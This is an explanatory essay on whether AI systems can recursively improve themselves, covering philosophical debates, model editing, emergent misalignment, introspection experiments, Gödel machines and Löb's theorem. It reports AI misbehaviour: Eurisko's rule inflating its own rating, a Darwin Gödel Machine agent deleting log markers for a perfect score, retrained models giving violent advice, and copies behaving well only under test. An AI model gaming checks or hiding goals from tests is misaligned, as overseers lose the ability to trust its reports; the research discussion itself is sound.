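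On this view, self-improvement happens at the level of civilization. Books, computers, mathematics and institutions hold most of human intelligence, and countless people have added to them. Civilization may one day produce an AI more intelligent than any individual, but that AI would be no more able to build something greater than itself than a single person is. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected human intelligence to keep increasing with civilization and AI, but at a linear pace.

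Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection was that people are too alike to show what a different kind of mind could do. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster. It couldn't have contained much entirely new machinery either, because of the way genes are shuffled in each generation. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population. Someone inherits all ten with a probability of

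0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

so evolution can hardly favour the combination until most of its parts are already common. People therefore share nearly all of their complex mental machinery. Yudkowsky asked why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also show, from the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets, that no human could walk on the Moon.

This is a strong reply to the argument from IQ. We can infer little about the limits of machines from the limits of human variation, as AlphaGo Zero had just shown in Go. But the reply shows only that we can't look at clever people and rule out an AI system finding improvements to itself.

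A simpler explanation for why clever people haven't upgraded their brains is that they lack the technology, as a reader called Carl pointed out in a discussion at Econlib (2013). People already use what influence they have over intelligence, by choosing partners or egg and sperm donors partly for it and by protecting their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency. Few would refuse a safe operation that made them much better at their work. With software, people can already rewrite it or add to it.

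Chollet's claim about circumstances is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky tested it in his reply by imagining AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast but who have to use ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. That would still be extraordinary, but if the researchers alternate between thinking and waiting for results, Amdahl's law implies that thinking must take up about 98% of the original time. Yudkowsky assumed that they would switch to smaller experiments to reduce the waiting, but most of the gain disappears if the experiments they need are large.

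The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a conclusion similar to Chollet's in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, writes that it examines the worry that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang imagined a person with an IQ of 300 who is supposed to be able to work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. He saw no reason to believe that intelligence works this way.

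The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, replied that this argument assumes steps that are too big. A teacher with an IQ of 300 may not be able to produce a pupil with an IQ of 350, but a pupil with 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would reach 350. As with Chalmers's generations of machines, this works only if the steps don't shrink too quickly.

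Chiang also doubted that intelligence has hidden "knobs" that a system could turn up without understanding how it works. cowtrix answered that computation is such a knob. People can't attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give a neural network more computation, and they don't need to understand the network that results. This describes progress in AI well, including since Chiang wrote. But developers turn this knob by buying chips and running longer or larger training. To do the same, an AI system would need money and permission more than an understanding of how it works.

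In another of Chiang's examples, a program as capable as an average programmer runs for a year at 100 times its normal speed. He compared this to locking a person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task, and apparently expected little to come of it. The tests of AI agents by Kirgis and colleagues give his view some support, since a shortage of time or money probably didn't cause the failures in the agents' papers.

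In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries mostly agreed with Chiang that recursive self-improvement happens in civilization as a whole, but objected that nobody develops AI in isolation. Search engines constantly respond to their users, neural networks learn from data that people produce, and researchers and AI systems look for improvements together. If he is right, Chiang's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because civilization can improve itself faster with AI systems taking part, even if no single system ever makes itself cleverer.

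### Teachers, parents, research communities and toolmakers

Since the surgeon is a poor match for most AI self-improvement, it is worth trying some other comparisons.

A model that writes training material for another model, or for a later version of itself, is quite like a teacher with a pupil. Because teacher and pupil are separate people, the pupil can learn while the teacher goes on thinking normally. Teachers also don't need to understand neurons, and some pupils end up better than their teachers. The comparison fails on how lessons spread, because a teacher has to explain calculus again every year, while a developer can copy a trained model. A teacher also can't give a pupil a larger brain. Pupils who surpass their teachers usually have other sources to learn from, such as books, rivals and the problems themselves. A model that learns only from its own answers needs a substitute for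 these sources, usually a reliable checker.

Parenthood is a closer comparison for MIRI's "child" agent. Parents create a separate mind without understanding how it develops, and they survive the process. But they choose very little of the child's design, and the child starts out helpless. Cegłowski made this helplessness a separate objection, the argument from childhood. He wrote that a young AI would need to deal with the world and with people at human speed, and that among animals childhood gets longer as intelligence increases, so we might have to look after the AI for decades.

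A copied agent begins with everything its parent knew, so it doesn't have to learn as a child does. A new model has to learn from the beginning, but it can learn from many people's experience at once. MIRI compared this with the experience of an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, or 100,000 visits in total. The UK's National Health Service handles roughly that many in 3.6 hours, so a year of its records would hold about 50,000 years of medical experience.

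The calculation is right about quantity, but a record of a visit contains much less than the doctor saw, and some lessons take time for anyone. If a surgeon invents a new operation today, nobody can know its five-year survival rate until five years have passed. Cegłowski's objection therefore holds for knowledge that isn't in any record yet, but it is weak for programming, where a test can take seconds.

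A research community avoids the surgeon's problem, since its members study other things or one another and pass on what they find. Cegłowski argued against superintelligence by pointing out that even brilliant people depend on communities. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* couldn't build a boat despite having a brilliant professor among them, and he thought Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island. MIRI thought communities supported the opposite conclusion, because AI systems can form one more easily than people can. One rack of computers might run several villages' worth of AI systems as capable as Einstein, and when one of them learned something, the others could learn it almost at once.

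Groups of people combine their abilities badly. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky mentioned a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Thousands of players together weren't thousands of times as good as one, and talking is a slow way for people to share their thinking.

But sharing a skill between copies of a neural network is harder than MIRI's description suggests. If one copy has trained on law and another on chemistry, their weights differ, and loading the first copy's weights into the second overwrites what it learned about chemistry. To get both skills in one network, someone usually has to train it on both kinds of material or find a way to merge the weights without damaging either skill. Passing on notes and computer code is easier, and works much as it does among people. Identical copies also tend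 to miss the same things, which makes them a less varied community than the same number of scientists. They also need factories, as Intel's designers do.

A mathematical argument also supports preferring communities to lone designers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) considers idealized machines that know things. Roughly, one machine "totally endorses" another if it knows how the other works and knows that everything the other knows is true. A chain of such endorsements can't go on forever, for much the same reason that nobody can count down forever from a whole number. So if each machine totally endorses the machine it designs, the line of machines must end. The proof does not rule out an endless line if designers collaborate.

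The theorem probably doesn't apply to neural networks. Models often state falsehoods, and a developer can have a complete copy of a model's weights and still not know whether what it has learned is true. The paper presents the result as a reason for scepticism about an intelligence explosion, not as proof that one is impossible.

The toolmaker is the best match for much of what AI systems do now. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology. A surgeon with a microscope and a scanner has the same kind of brain as a surgeon a century ago, but can do operations that were impossible then. AlphaEvolve's faster code and the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tools are improvements in techne.

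Toolmakers also depend on everyone else. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that getting machines to improve machines means advancing the whole economy, which nearly all people and machines are already doing. Hanson objects on similar grounds to the idea of one laboratory racing ahead alone.

Some sceptics see AI systems as still only the surgeon's tools. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that even when models take part in evolutionary searches, people define the range of possible changes, the ways of making them and the measure of success. People do define the measure of success in the Darwin Gödel Machine and in most other systems that researchers have tested. But the argument is less accurate about how changes are made in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because each agent writes the next changes with tools that earlier agents altered.

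The comparison with a toolmaker fails when a tool becomes part of its maker. Unlike a better microscope, which never changes how a surgeon's brain develops, a better training program can help produce the next model, and the improvement can end up in that model's weights. That model may then write better training programs.

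## Whether an AI system can understand and edit its own workings

An AI system can experiment safely on spare copies of itself, but the copies don't show it what to change. Cegłowski suspects that AI systems are as interconnected as brains. If he is right, a skill may depend on billions of weights that are also used for other things, and the system may find nothing it can usefully edit by hand.

Some people claim that no mind can fully understand itself. They usually argue that such a mind would have to contain a complete model of itself. That model would be part of the mind, so it would have to contain a model of itself too, and so on without end.

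### A program with its own complete description

Computer programs can avoid this regress. Programmers use the word "quine" for a program that prints its own code exactly, and the trick also works in English:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again, including the quotation. The quoted text is only half of the whole, so nothing has to contain itself. The reader uses it twice, once to produce the instruction and once to produce the quotation. In the programming language Python, a quine takes one line:

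`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The symbol %r marks where the program inserts a quoted copy of the text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare the program with a self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann began designing on paper in the late 1940s. His machine follows a blueprint to build a new body, and separately copies the blueprint without interpreting it.

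The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result in 1938, his second recursion theorem. Let f be any mechanical procedure that turns one program into another. Then there is a program e such that

e behaves exactly like f(e)

To prove this, for any program u, let D(u) be the program that runs u on u's own code and then runs the output as a program. Let v be the program that takes any code u and outputs f(D(u)), and let e be D(v). Running e means running v on its own code, which outputs f(D(v)), and then running that output. Since D(v) is e, e runs f(e).

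If f turns each program into one that prints the original's code, then e is a quine. If f produces a program that simulates the original for a million steps and looks for faults, then e does this to itself. So a program can have its complete description and do any calculation on it. (In practice it rarely needs the trick, because it can simply open the file that contains its code.)

A description of a system is useful for editing it only to someone who can predict what a change will do. A surgeon can order a copy of their own genome, about three billion letters long, but can't work out from it which letters to change to become a better surgeon. A file of seven billion weights describes a neural network completely, but it is about as unhelpful for deciding which weights to change to improve the network.

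An AI system doesn't need to understand all of its workings to edit them. Probably nobody understands the whole of a modern operating system, but programmers repair faults in one every day. Each needs to understand only a small part and how it connects to the rest. This depends on the system having parts that someone can understand separately.

### Documented minds and simple programs

Rabbit brains baffle neuroscientists in many of the same ways as human brains, which suggests that self-reference is not the main obstacle to understanding our own minds. If it were, other minds should be much easier to understand. One explanation is that all brains evolved without a plan, with new features added to old ones, and that living tissue is hard to examine while it works.

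On this view, a mind with a different design might be fairly easy to upgrade. Such a mind could consist of separate modules with source code, explanatory notes and sometimes a proof that a module does its job. A few modules could be neural networks that nobody understands, but they would be labelled with what they do and what the other modules assume about them. The owner could start a new copy with twice the memory for storing facts, or on chips that run twice as fast. A serious fault would probably be obvious, and the chance of missing a subtle one is a reason for caution but doesn't make the upgrade impossible.

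The opposing argument is that code seems easy to edit only because present programs are simple, so the fact that rewriting a program is easier than brain surgery doesn't show that an advanced AI system could easily rewrite itself. Physically, rearranging matter on a disk isn't obviously easier than rearranging it in a brain. Programmers find editing code easy because they have languages in which they can write "sort this list" instead of setting thousands of switches. They could invent those languages because the programs were so much simpler than the people writing them. An AI system trying to edit its own mind might not have that advantage.

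People design an AI system's training procedure, but their advantage in understanding the system, compared with a brain, is smaller than this suggests. They also know a good deal about how genes and schooling affect children, yet they can't alter an adult's brain to add a particular ability.

Neural networks mostly support the argument about simplicity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". A large language model is like the documented mind if almost all of it were inside one of the modules that nobody understands. Its parts don't have separate jobs either, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

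Researchers can partly untangle this mixture by training a second network to split it into features that people can name, such as one for a particular city. By mid-2024, they had done this for models with billions of weights. But Barez and colleagues list several problems with the method, including duplicate features and features that change when someone repeats the analysis with a different random start.

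The documented-mind argument is right on one point, that brains are hard to study partly because they are hard to measure. Neural networks don't have this problem. A researcher can record every number in a network while it runs, change one, repeat exactly the same input, and then restore the original, which no neuroscientist can do with an animal's brain.

### Editing one fact and editing thousands

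In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used this access to change single facts in language models. To find where a model stores a fact, they scrambled the name in a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored the network's internal numbers one place at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". Restoring the numbers in some of the middle layers had the strongest effect. They then changed the weights in one such layer so that the model's answers placed the tower in Rome.

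A simplified version of the edit shows why it works and why it has side effects. Let W be the layer's table of weights. When the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the layer receives a list of numbers, k, which we can scale to have length 1. It multiplies k by W, and later layers turn the result into "Paris". If v is an output that would lead to "Rome", the new weights are

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The output for k is now exactly v. For any other input j of length 1, the output changes by

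(v − Wk) × (k · j)

The last term measures the overlap between the two inputs, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. If the Louvre's input overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 5%, the edit shifts the Louvre's output by 5% of the amount it shifts the tower's.

One shift of that size probably does no harm. But a large model stores so many facts that their inputs can't all be free of overlap, and the small shifts accumulate. If they point in random directions, n edits disturb an unedited fact by about

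0.05 × √n

times the size of a full edit. The disturbance reaches 50% after 100 edits and 100% after 400. By then the model may be as wrong about the Louvre as if someone had edited that fact on purpose.

Practical methods choose corrections that disturb other inputs less, but they don't eliminate the disturbance. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that as edits accumulated, models lost earlier edits and general abilities, first gradually and then abruptly. AlphaEdit, a method published in 2025, removes the part of each correction that would affect a sample of facts worth keeping. This allows many more edits, though it protects only what the sample represents.

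Successful editing also doesn't prove that the editor understands how the model stores facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Facts are also fairly easy to target because each has one subject and one answer, unlike a skill such as designing experiments. There is no comparable method for finding that skill in the weights and increasing it.

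### When narrow retraining changes everything else

Retraining avoids choosing weights by hand, but its effects can also spread beyond the behavior being trained. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The retrained model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

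Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same. So the side effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which someone looking only at the code would have missed.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more systematically. They retrained eight models with public weights on each of 13 narrow datasets, and tested them with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of bad behaviour before retraining and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

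shift = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 50% to 75% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible result.

The average shift across all the datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Training on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible. Some of the range may have other causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, which may have lowered some of its marks. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the retraining method left much of it untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

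Their results show that a developer could easily miss such a change. On average, models retrained on insecure code gave no bad answers to the eight questions used in many earlier studies, but they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Nobody has settled why the effect spreads so widely. The training may strengthen a bad character that the model already knew how to imitate, or the model may pick up the intention behind the examples. But the side effects seem partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training shifted a model's internal numbers in similar ways for the training questions and for unrelated ones. The numbers recorded before training also helped to predict how well aligned the later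 answers would be.

This is a practical problem for systems that train on their own graded output. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by rewarding models for cheating on harmless tasks. A model that learns to exploit a weak checker could therefore get worse in ways unrelated to the task it was practising.

### What models can report about their own states

A system could choose its edits better if it could observe what goes on inside it. Lermen considers this kind of self-transparency necessary for true recursive self-improvement. Asking a chatbot how it works is a poor test of this ability, because its training data contain many descriptions of AI systems and of people examining their own thoughts. A model may correctly answer that it is a neural network without having observed anything inside itself.

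*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that try to avoid this problem by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it notices. Lindsey recorded the network's internal numbers, called activations, while Claude prepared to answer "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented "dust". He then added this pattern to the activations during a different conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

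To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The required order ruled out cases where the model wrote about dust first and inferred the injection from its own text. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect one. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

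These results are good evidence that an internal state can affect what a model reports about itself. But the models failed four times as often as they succeeded. After "ocean" was injected, for example, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that the models may have invented other details, such as how an injected thought felt.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this detection works in models with public weights. In the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, some features in the middle of the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The paper also reports that models lack the ability before the later stages of training. In one family of models, it first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, although that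 training wasn't about introspection.

The same study improved detection with two small edits. The first removed a direction in the activations that is associated with refusing requests. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the list of activations, the edit replaces x with

x − (x · r)r

The first edit raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The second edit, which added one fixed list of numbers to the activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts that the researchers hadn't used to find those numbers, with no increase in false alarms. So the models could notice far more than they normally reported.

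Models may detect changes to their internal states only crudely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large public models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". The result also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), simply asking a model whether someone had injected a concept gave a 0.3% chance of "yes" after an injection and 0.2% without one.

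In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. They added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four public models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their result doesn't directly overturn his. But it suggests that the public models have something closer to a general ability to detect anything unusual than an ability to examine their own states.

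They also re-examined a test in which models had to predict a measure of their own internal activity. The measure showed how strongly a model favoured a remembered fact, such as the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights chose the correct category out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The model could therefore have got its score without access to its internal state.

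Another way to test for special access is to train two models on the same information about one of them. If that model still predicts its own behaviour better than the other does, it may be using information the other can't access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no advantage. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a similar advantage when models learn to describe their internal features.

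These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different kinds of self-knowledge. In the 2025 study, models also explained other models better when the two were more alike. A near-copy might therefore explain a model almost as well as the model explains itself. That would be good enough for self-improvement, since a system could study a paused copy of itself with the same tools that human researchers use. But none of these tests measured whether a model can identify which of its weights to change. Naming a concept that a researcher has just injected is a much more limited task than finding the source of a weakness in reasoning.

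### Is introspection a threshold for recursive self-improvement?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. Von Neumann suggested that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose introspection as the equivalent threshold for AI.

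They describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, passes the record to an evaluator V, and gives the verdict to a modifier M:

new program = M(V(record of the simulated program))

Kleene's theorem guarantees that there are programs that can rewrite their own code. There is also a proof that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries possible texts one at a time until it reaches the right one, so the program could become useless just as surely as brilliant. This second result therefore shows that every part of the program can be rewritten, but not that rewriting leads to improvement.

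Their other main theorem is that complete, deliberate self-modification requires a program to contain a description of itself. The theorem assumes that nobody gives the program its own code, which is routinely false on ordinary computers. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, reads its code from a file. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recognize this exception but say that a system with such help isn't autonomous. That may be a reasonable definition of autonomy, but opening a file for an agent gives it no advice about what to change, so the exception covers most of the cases people care about.

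The theorem also excludes blind changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang associate these with degeneration, but earlier in the paper they explain that random changes to the blueprint of von Neumann's machine could lead to Darwinian evolution. Blind changes can add up to improvements if a good test removes the failures, as with the surgeon who had a thousand copies of one brain.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang are right that a present language model can't read all its own weights at once. Seven billion weights, at one piece of text each, would fill a window of a million pieces 7,000 times. Their argument that errors would grow with each cycle is less convincing. They reason that self-description in weights can only be approximate, because weights are numbers and not symbols. But a computer stores those numbers as exact strings of binary digits, so a program can copy them without error, although understanding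 them is difficult.

The paper presents no new data, but it points out that many self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds. A lack of introspection could explain this, but so could unreliable checking or training on a model's own mistakes, both of which the paper also discusses.

A weaker version of the conjecture is more plausible. If one change in a thousand helps and a system chooses blindly, it needs about 1,000 trials for each success. If it understands itself well enough to pick changes that help one time in ten, it needs about ten. The number of trials would then fall gradually as self-knowledge grows, rather than dropping at a sharp threshold. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual.

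### How far direct editing goes

An agent can already edit its scaffold deliberately, because people wrote that code in a readable language. With access to a model's weights, it could also use known methods to change a fact the model has learned or weaken a tendency such as refusal. These edits require some knowledge of what the weights do, but they change only a small part of what a model has learned. No one has yet established a way to locate a general skill in a large model and improve it by rewriting the weights responsible.

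Retraining doesn't require this knowledge, because the learning algorithm adjusts every weight whether or not anyone knows what that weight does. Even the single list of numbers that raised Gemma's detection rate came from training, though the researchers chose where to add it and what to reward.

The interconnection Cegłowski describes is a serious obstacle to an AI system trying to rewrite its own weights directly, but a much smaller one to a system that can start a training run. The second system needs data, computation and a reliable way to score its performance. It can get better at a task without identifying where the improvement is stored, though it may not detect what else the training has changed.

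## How a system could check that a changed version is better and keeps its goals

After a system edits or retrains a copy of itself, it has to decide whether the copy should replace it. It makes that decision using its current abilities and goals, and the changed version may judge the change differently.

A new version's approval of a change is poor evidence that the change was good, because the change may have altered the goals the new version judges by. Suppose an agent schedules hospital appointments and aims to keep waiting times short. A proposed change would make it much faster but would also shift its aim to filling as many appointments as possible. The present agent would reject the change if it noticed the shift. The changed agent would approve because the appointment book was full.

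Testing how fast the copy makes schedules wouldn't reveal the shift in its goals, because two agents with different goals will get the same score unless some test case brings the goals into conflict. A change can also damage the system's ability to notice the damage.

### Proof before every change

One answer is to accept a change only after proving that it is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked this out for the theoretical program after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named. It would work as follows:

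1. People write a starting program with two parts. One part acts in the world, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs.
2. They also supply axioms, the statements from which proofs begin. These describe the hardware, the starting program, what people know about the environment, and how much each outcome is worth.
3. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove that

   value of switching to the rewrite now > value of keeping the present program

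4. If it finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher. Otherwise it goes on searching.

"Value" here means the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, measured by its present goals. A rewrite that changed the goals would have to serve the old goals better than keeping them would, so the hospital agent's change of goals would normally fail the check.

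The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of keeping the present program, includes whatever that program might find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 points if it never changed, and 105 with a rewrite. If another hour of searching would lose 2 points but turn up a rewrite worth 110, keeping the present program is worth 108, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any switch it does make is the best available, given its axioms and the way it searches. In a talk published by Serious Science, he asked what would stop later changes from being destructive, and answered that the proof for the first change has to account for that change's later consequences, including further changes.

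The search itself is the main practical difficulty. Schmidhuber's machine tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If each step of such a program is one of two possible instructions, a program of n steps gets a share of about

1 ÷ 2ⁿ

If a program needs one second to write its proof, the total search takes roughly 1,000 seconds when the program has ten steps and about 36 million years when it has fifty. A Gödel machine may rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it has to find a proof for that rewrite first. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

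Even with unlimited time, the machine would have to pass up any improvement that it couldn't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists, but people often adopt improvements without a formal proof. Surgeons, for example, began washing their hands because fewer patients died when they did.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different doubt, about the probabilities an agent must assume before it can prove anything about the world, such as how likely each kind of environment is and how reliable its own memory is. If those are arbitrary, its proofs about the world are no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates. This seems right. A proof can guarantee that a rewrite follows from the axioms, but nobody can yet state a large neural network's goals as an axiom.

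### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, and so on. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *tiling agents*, in a purely logical setting, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that all their conclusions will be true.

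Suppose an agent controls a boiler and opens a valve only after proving that this is safe. It wants to replace itself with a successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule, but finds proofs faster. The obvious argument for the replacement has three steps:

1. The successor will open the valve only if it has proved that opening the valve is safe.
2. If the successor has proved this, it is true.
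3. So the successor will open the valve only if that is safe.

The second step looks harmless, but the agent usually can't prove it. The reason is a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955. Let Prov(X) mean "there is a proof of X from these axioms". For any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem as:

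if the system proves "Prov(X) → X", then the system proves X

So the agent can prove "if there is a proof that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It would have to work out each of the successor's decisions in advance, which removes most of the reason for building a faster successor. If the agent instead assumed, as a new axiom, that everything provable from its axioms, including the new one, is true, the theorem would let it prove that 0 = 1. From that it could prove that any action was safe.

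The theorem has a short proof that uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of this sentence, then X." The starting assumption is that the system can prove Prov(X) → X.

1. A proof of L would give the system a proof of X, because L promises X once there is a proof of L. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(X).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives Prov(L) → X.
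3. That is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since it can check that it has proved L, it gets X from step 2.

The difficulty arises even if the successor is no cleverer than the original. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent that considers editing itself can't even affirm that its reasoning before the edit is sound. Schmidhuber's result has a related gap, because it assumes that the machine's axioms don't contradict one another, which the machine could not prove from those axioms. If a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in control, the machine also has to establish that acting on future proofs will have good results.

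An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus "everything T₀ proves is true", and let T₂ add the same statement about T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent can't approve a successor that also uses T₀. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations instead of two, but each successor can prove less than its parent.

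Later work has tried several solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests allowing the second agent only to help with proofs, not to act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that gives mathematical statements probabilities instead of demanding proof, and showed that such a reasoner can come to trust its own later estimates. The method needs far too much computation to run in practice.

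*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the trouble extends beyond mathematical proof to logics of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, an assumption with the same form as the boiler agent's second step. When an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, these logics become inconsistent, as do the usual logics of belief. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the contradiction and still describe something like human knowledge and belief, but they don't provide a way to check a particular successor.

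Sceptics doubt that the obstacle matters much. Human reasoning doesn't seem to run into it, and engineers already verify complicated programs by examining what the programs do. An AI system could also choose successors that are easy to check. For example, it could divide all the situations a successor might face into a few hundred types and confirm that no sequence of them leads to disaster.

Defenders reply that it isn't enough for the system to approve the next version. The millionth version may use designs that the first couldn't understand, so the first needs a general reason to expect each version to choose its successor well. Löb's theorem blocks that kind of argument. The reply is good if people want one system to start an endless series without further supervision, but they need much less assurance if they are willing to inspect each new version. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*,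 a post about research on tiling agents, proposed a compromise in which part of the learning algorithm stays fixed and everything else can become very powerful.

### Trying the change on a copy

The other answer is to test the change on a copy. The system would run the copy in a sandbox (a closed environment where it can do no harm) and try it on problems the change should help with and problems it might make the copy worse at.

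People who favour this approach argue that software with serious faults often works fairly well. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 well even though, for a time, it received a penalty for reaching level 25, which is an achievement in the game. On this view, most bad changes would make a system learn a little less efficiently but leave it competent enough to find and undo the mistake.

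The opposing view is that some faults hide one another. Suppose one error makes a learning algorithm lower the score when it should raise it, and a second error reverses the sign of the score. The two errors cancel, so the system learns normally. If someone corrects only one, the system trains itself to do as badly as possible. Those who trust testing answer that nobody could miss such a failure, which is true when the score measures the right thing and the checking system still works.

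Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, shows what can happen when a change affects the checking. It rated the worth of each of its rules of thumb and raised the rating when a rule led to something valuable. Lenat once noticed that a new rule's rating kept rising. The rule did nothing useful; it looked for valuable discoveries and added its name to the list of rules responsible for them. Other rules triggered themselves repeatedly, and Lenat had to find the fault and restart the program. He eventually prevented Eurisko from changing some of its code.

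A sandbox alone wouldn't have caught this rule, because the program was getting better by Eurisko's own measure. Similarly, the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got its perfect score by deleting the log markers.

A good test can still measure the wrong ability. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential to produce better descendants. For example, a system that keeps only the top scorer might keep an agent that solves 50% of the problems but whose descendants never pass 52%, and delete one that solves 45% but would have had a descendant that reaches 60%.

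Testing for goals has the extra difficulty that a copy capable enough to recognize a test might behave well only until the test is over. Even an honest copy may later face situations that nobody thought to include in the test.

### A million small edits

People who want proofs sometimes illustrate the limits of testing by imagining a person whose brain runs as software. He wants to become far more intelligent without losing his values, so he goes through an enormous number of small changes to himself, using careful human judgement to decide which are safe. They expect him to end up with quite different values or stop functioning, unless he works out how sure he would have to be about each change and gives up on most of them.

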